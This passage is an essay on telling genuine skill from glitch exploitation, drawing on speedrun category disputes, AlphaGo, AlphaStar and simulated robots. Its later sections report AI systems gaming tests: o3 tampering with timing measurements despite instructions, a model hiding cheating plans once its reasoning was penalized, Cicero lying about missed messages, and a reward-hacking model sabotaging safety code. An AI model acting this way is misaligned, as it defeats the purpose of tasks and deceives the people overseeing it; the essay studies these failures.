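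Researchers often combine these methods. OpenAI did so to keep its hide-and-seek agents inside the arena, but the agents went on to find box surfing. After a patch removes one exploit, the next search favours whichever remaining exploit earns the most reward.

A search that finds nothing can't show that the repairs are complete. Suppose a remaining glitch turns up once in 10 million random attempts. A search of one million attempts has a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a later search of 100 million is almost certain to find it. A clean result therefore applies only to searches of about that size and kind, and a better optimizer or a faster computer can find glitches that the earlier search missed. Zhou and colleagues, for example, nearly eliminated one kind of false contact, but they also found objects that stuck to open grippers or passed through them, and have not repaired those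 errors.

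## How to tell superhuman skill from exploiting a glitch

In March 2016, AlphaGo won its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, after shocking Go players with Move 37. The move was a shoulder hit (a diagonal approach to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn early to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake, according to an interview with DeepMind's David Silver that Dharna and colleagues reprint.

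The seekers that rode on boxes in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game also surprised experts and raised their score. But box surfing would disappear if someone fixed the environment so that agents could no longer push themselves along in mid-air. Move 37 doesn't depend on such an error. The rules of Go are short and complete, and a person could place the same stone on a wooden board with the same effect.

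People can also learn from such moves. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals partly by betting many times the size of the pot, a habit they associated with bad players. The professionals lost even though the researchers showed them, at the end of each day, the hidden cards the program had held. Such large bets have since become much more common in high-stakes poker.

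Adoption by experts isn't enough to show that a strategy is free of glitches, though, because speedrunners adopt glitches all the time.

### Speedrun categories

Speedrunners can hold separate competitions with written rules, so they don't need to decide whether glitches are legitimate in general. In the any% category, a player can complete as little of the game as they like and use any trick that the rules don't ban. Glitchless categories ban glitches, and "no major glitches" categories ban only the most disruptive ones.

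Super Mario Bros. shows how much difference this makes:

| Category | Fastest human run | Fastest tool-assisted run |
|---|---|---|
| Any%, with glitches | 4:54.299 | 4:54.265 |
| Glitchless | 5:02.685 | 5:02.485 |

The speedrunner Niftski holds both human records, the first from October 2026 and the second from January 2024. In the best tool-assisted runs, glitches save 8.22 seconds. The human record with glitches is two frames behind its tool-assisted equivalent, and the glitchless record is 12 frames behind its own. Almost all of the 8.4 seconds between the two human records therefore comes from the glitches rather than from better execution.

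Performing the glitches still takes great skill. For the wall-jump glitch in this game, Mario's feet have to hit the wall exactly at the boundary between two blocks, and the player usually has one frame to press the button, according to *Useful Glitches*, a guide on speedrun.com.

Speedrunning categories don't always follow the designers' intentions either. Nintendo hid warp zones in Super Mario Bros. that let players skip levels. The "warpless" category bans this intended feature but allows wall jumps and several other glitches.

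Tool-assisted runs have their own lists because their makers don't play in real time. One tool-assisted run finishes Super Mario Bros. in 4:54.032, but it presses left and right at the same time, which an ordinary NES controller doesn't allow. The 4:54.265 run avoids this, as human players must, so it is a fairer comparison with human runs. For human any% runs under 4:57, *Category Rearrangement*, a notice on the game's leaderboard, requires a recording of the player's whole session. Players who use an emulator must also show their inputs on screen. These rules help moderators check that a person performed the run.

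### Disputes over "glitchless"

Players of The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time have struggled to agree on what counts as a glitch. One dispute began when a player called Rosewater discovered Gate Skip, which gets the young hero, Link, over a gate that normally blocks the way to the desert. A bomb blast throws Link off a high platform, and he swings his sword in mid-air to travel further. The trick saves four to five minutes but requires many inputs on exact frames. According to Kotaku, players thought it was possible only with tools until Daniel Baamonde, who held the glitchless record, managed it without them.

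Gate Skip uses only mechanics that work as intended. Bombs are supposed to push Link, and his sword attack is supposed to carry him forwards. But the skip changed the route so much that some players wanted to ban it. Makai, who held second place, explained that Western players judged the technique, while Japanese players also judged its result.

The players eventually settled on two glitchless categories. TASVideos quotes the principle behind the looser one, Glitchless Any%, as "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." Link may leave the map and walk along the outside of the level if he gets there without a banned technique. But dropping a bomb on one boss from the room above is banned, because it works only because the boss hasn't finished loading and the game puts its vulnerable area in the wrong place.

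The stricter category, Glitchless All Main Quests, is meant to feel like a playthrough without glitches. Its rules ban leaving the map and require the player to finish all eight main dungeons, among other tasks. TASVideos gives a human record of 3 hours, 36 minutes and 5 seconds for it in May 2023. The human record in the looser category was 2 hours, 12 minutes and 14 seconds in February 2023. The stricter definition therefore added 84 minutes to the human record, while the best tool-assisted run in each category was only about 15 minutes faster than the human one.

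Older rules on ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time* page banned leaving the map but allowed Link to open underwater chests in his iron boots. The Glitchless Any% rules allow the first and ban the second. Under the old rules, any questionable trick missing from the list of allowed techniques was "probably banned".

Players have had similar arguments about other games. In *About glitchless runs*, a forum thread about Prince of Persia, one player objected that supposedly glitchless runs ended with a trick that kills the final villain in one hit. Another replied that the category was now called "No Major Glitches" and that this glitch was minor. A commenter on TASVideos' *Submission #4381* opposed any glitchless category for Super Mario Bros. because the runs would look so similar. TASVideos accepted both Ocarina of Time categories, partly because their rules were clear and the runs differed from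 others on the site.

### Assumed rules and enforced rules

Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* (2014) separates the "implicit" rules that players assume from the "explicit" rules that a game's code enforces, which most players never see written down. In *Ocarina of Time*, an implicit rule might be that Link can't walk through doors. In one room, the explicit rule is that he can't pass through the door unless a well-timed sideways hop puts him slightly inside the wall.

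On this view, speedrunners break implicit rules but can't break explicit ones, so whether they cheat depends on which rules a person has in mind. A learning agent is in a similar position, but it usually starts without assumptions about how the game should be played, such as what doors are for.

Scully-Blaker also distinguishes "finesse" runs, which leave the game's world and story largely intact, from "deconstructive" runs, which use glitches to skip large parts of them. The finesse example is Andrew Gardikis's 2011 run of Super Mario Bros. in just under five minutes, and the deconstructive example is a Super Mario 64 run that collected no stars and took 6 minutes and 41 seconds. The boundary is uncertain, because Gardikis had used a wall jump and a wrong warp in an earlier record, and today's glitchless rules ban both.

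Even the rules in the code aren't always fixed. In Pokémon Yellow, players can corrupt the game's memory so that the hero leaves his house and arrives in the Hall of Fame instead of his home town, with no Pokémon and a playing time of 0:00. Scully-Blaker suggests that the code then becomes another set of assumptions.

Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (2021), objects that nobody can say what an "average player" assumes. For example, one dungeon in *Ocarina of Time* is full of solid-looking walls that Link has to walk through. The rules enforced by the code don't settle what to allow either, because programmers deliberately put cheat codes into games, but speedrunners reject them.

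Ricksand proposes asking whether a technique contradicts what is physically true in the game's fictional world. Bombs push people in Link's world, so he may use one to jump further, but nothing in that world allows him to slip through a solid wall. This rule handles many cases well, but a determined fan could describe almost any glitch as magic, and Ricksand admits that it can't help with abstract games that have no fictional world. The rule would also disqualify most existing glitchless runs.

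### Five tests

These disputes and the earlier machine examples suggest five ways to judge a surprising strategy.

**The designer's intention.** Nintendo removed the backward long jump from a later version of Super Mario 64, which is good evidence that the company hadn't wanted it. But designers don't foresee everything they would approve of. Nobody at DeepMind planned Move 37, for example. Gate Skip combines intended mechanics to produce an unintended result. Ricksand separates such tricks from glitches, in which the mechanic itself is unintended.

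Running a strategy in the system being simulated can show whether its success came from a simulator error. This is why TASVideos bans tricks that depend on emulator bugs. However, the test can't expose a glitch in the original system, such as the backward long jump, which works on an original Nintendo 64. A strategy can also work in reality and still be unacceptable. The fusion controller, for example, strained its reactor's magnetic coils. The researchers then removed those coils from the controller's available actions, and it learned to hold the plasma steady without them.

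Testing whether a strategy survives small changes to the game measures reliability better than legitimacy. A memorized sequence of moves often fails if the game starts slightly differently, but some excellent moves also fail when the position changes. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol might have been a mistake if one nearby stone had been elsewhere. It makes more sense to change the position and let AlphaGo choose again, which tests the policy instead of the move. An exploit can also pass this test, as box surfing did when it worked across many layouts.

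When players agree on written rules, their times are comparable, even if the rules are imperfect. But players can change their minds, and Ricksand points out that the same run could be a record one year and invalid the next. Most machine experiments have no community of players, so the researchers alone decide what counts as valid.

One test is whether the behavior serves the purpose at hand. A speedrunner wants to finish a game quickly, so a shortcut through a wall is a success. A company testing whether its levels work would treat the same shortcut as a bug. This test is weak when people can pick the purpose after seeing the result. A researcher who set out to teach a robot to walk shouldn't be able to call a failure a success by announcing that the aim was to find simulator bugs.

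The simulated humanoid that glided on its hips is a particularly hard case for these tests. It moved this way after researchers removed the rule that ends a run when the robot falls. Batra and colleagues wanted to collect many different ways of moving, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't move without its feet ever touching the ground, but the gliding robot kept both feet off the ground almost all the time.

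Dharna and colleagues group this case with box surfing as an exploitation of bugs in a physics engine, but in their account of the experiment they describe only a rule that the researchers had deliberately removed, not a bug. By contrast, Krakovna and colleagues describe another simulated walker that exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The two movements sound alike, so a video might not show which one relied on faulty physics.

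| Strategy | Did the designers intend it? | Does it work in the reference system? | Does it survive small changes? | Do players accept it? | Is it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | They intended the rules but didn't foresee the move | Yes | The policy does, but the move may not | Yes | Yes, for winning at Go |
| Box surfing | No | No, judged against real physics | Yes, across many layouts | No outside players, but the researchers kept it | For studying competition, but not for training robots |
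| Backward long jump | No | Yes, on the original game | It works in several places, but a repaired speed limit would stop it | In some categories | For finishing quickly, but not for experiencing the whole game |
| Gate Skip | They intended the mechanics but not the result | Yes, a player has done it | No, one frame can ruin it | They split over it | For finishing quickly, but not for a contest about ordinary movement |
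| Hip-gliding | The usual task forbids it, but the experiment allowed it | No test reported | No test reported | No outside players | For collecting varied movements, but not for upright walking |

Only Move 37 does well on every test. The backward long jump fails the first test but passes the second, because the designers' mistake it exploits is part of the real game. Box surfing and Gate Skip get opposite results when the game is changed slightly, although Gate Skip has the better claim to follow the game's rules.

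Whether a result is real and whether it counts are separate questions. Testing whether the result transfers to another setting helps answer the first, and making small changes to the original setting shows how dependable the result is. Whether it counts depends on the purpose of the task. The designers' intentions are evidence of that purpose, and the players' rules are a written version of it. Anyone who calls an agent "superhuman" should therefore name the rules under which it beat people, since a record in the any% category, which allows glitches, doesn't show that the agent would also hold the glitchless record.

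### Superhuman inputs

A program can also have an unfair advantage without exploiting a glitch, because it can press buttons faster and more precisely than a person. Even human speedrunners argue about equipment. In early 2026, Super Mario Bros. players voted to ban switching between a keyboard and a controller during a run, then reversed the decision in July.

The best-known dispute about a machine concerns AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind also reported an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds and attributed the wins to better decisions, not faster clicking.

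Critics replied that the averages were misleading. Professionals click repeatedly on the same spot to keep their hands moving, and TLO's keyboard settings inflated his count further. Far more of AlphaStar's actions had an effect. During battles, its rate rose above 1,500 actions per minute, and each click landed exactly where intended. These versions of AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map at once, while people have to move a camera.

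DeepMind's researchers answered that they had set AlphaStar's limits based on human play: 600 actions per minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute. But the first limit still allowed the kind of burst that critics complained about. It permitted 50 actions in 5 seconds, and if AlphaStar used them all in the first 2 seconds, its rate for those seconds would be 1,500 per minute.

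A new version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera lost a live game to MaNa. DeepMind then tightened the action limit to 22 in any 5 seconds, or 264 per minute, not counting repeated actions. Under these conditions, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the game's European server in 2019. TLO, who had advised on the limits, said its control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman.

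The later result shows that AlphaStar could play very well without the fastest bursts, but not that it would have won the original matches 5–0 without them. Even under the new limits, its clicks were more precise than a person's. The dispute was therefore about whether the matches compared strategy or dexterity. AlphaStar's play wasn't an engine exploit, because every command was legal and would also have worked in a version of the game with its bugs fixed.

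Human limits are also hard to predict. Finishing Super Mario 64 without stars once seemed possible only with tools, until a player managed it by repeatedly pausing the game to reach the right frame. In 2018, Super Mario Bros. players dismissed a faster version of one wrong warp as too difficult for a person, but Niftski used it to set a record in 2023.

### Telling agents the rules

An ordinary reinforcement learner can't read a list of banned techniques the way a person starting a glitchless run can, so researchers have to build each rule into the reward, the environment or the available actions. A language-model agent can read the list but might still break the rules.

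METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 often cheated when asked to make programs run faster, for example by tampering with how a test measured time. On one task, o3 still cheated in most attempts after the researchers told it not to. When they asked whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. At least in these cases, the model could recognise the problem when asked, so explaining the goal more clearly probably wouldn't have been enough.

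Instructions worked better in *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini. They gave models coding problems whose tests contradicted the written requirements, so a model could pass only by breaking the requirements. A strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating from most of the shorter problems to about 1 percent of them. The instruction helped much less on larger software projects. These models are more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

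Training a model not to state plans to cheat can make its cheating harder to find. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to exploit a test. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

An agent can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary language. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so that it generally wouldn't lie about what it was about to do. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, described the result in Dharna and colleagues' August 2026 collection. When Cicero planned to betray an ally, a filter rejected every honest message as a bad move, so Cicero sent none. On the next turn, it often apologized and falsely said it hadn't seen the ally's message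 in time, which was a claim about the past rather than its plans.

The written rules for speedruns have similar gaps. The Glitchless Any% rules apply their principle only "to the extent that common sense allows", and players who aren't sure whether they have passed through a wall illegally should ask a moderator. An agent given the same rules would also need someone to ask. When GPT-6 Astra borrowed a StarCraft bot in October 2026, the organiser removed the copied code rather than rely on a new instruction.

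Anthropic tested allowing cheating instead of banning it in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those methods worked. One method made a program exit early with a signal that the test counted as success.

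Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tests. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage safety research code in 12 percent of attempts. The researchers then repeated the training, but told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable because it would help them understand the tests. The model still learned to cheat, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

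A likely explanation is that a model trained to cheat against its instructions also learns to ignore what people want, while a model with permission learns only that this task allows the trick. Permission didn't improve the coding solutions, so the tests still needed fixing. The experiment started by teaching the model how to cheat, which may have made the effect larger than in ordinary training.

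### Exploits as failures and as discoveries

The case for treating exploits as failures is strongest when someone needs the skill that the agent avoided learning. A robot that only appears to grasp an object can't pick anything up. Krakovna and colleagues argue that better algorithms may make the problem worse, because a weak one might miss an intricate loophole and settle for something closer to the intended solution. They also warn against dismissing simulator bugs as irrelevant to the real world. A traffic management system could exploit a security flaw in the road network's software that the system's designers had tacitly assumed didn't exist.

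People who value exploits as creative point out that the same kind of search finds things nobody would have thought to ask for. Dharna and colleagues cite antennas that flew in space and were designed by evolutionary search. They also cite Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's argument that a fixed goal can prevent discoveries, because the early steps towards a difficult goal often don't look like progress.

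The physicist Mario Krenn's experience shows why it can be a mistake to patch a strange result immediately. In 2014, Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from lasers, crystals and other equipment to search for complicated forms of quantum entanglement, a link between particles such as photons. The program had two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states, so Krenn expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but a week later the program had found 10.

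The result looked like a bug because it exceeded what Krenn believed was possible. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn found that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about. Either crystal could have produced all the photons, and this uncertainty about their source supplied the extra dimension. The physicists extended the idea to other experiments and found a connection with graph theory. Other groups have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory. If Krenn had told the program to reject any result above nine dimensions, it would have discarded this one.
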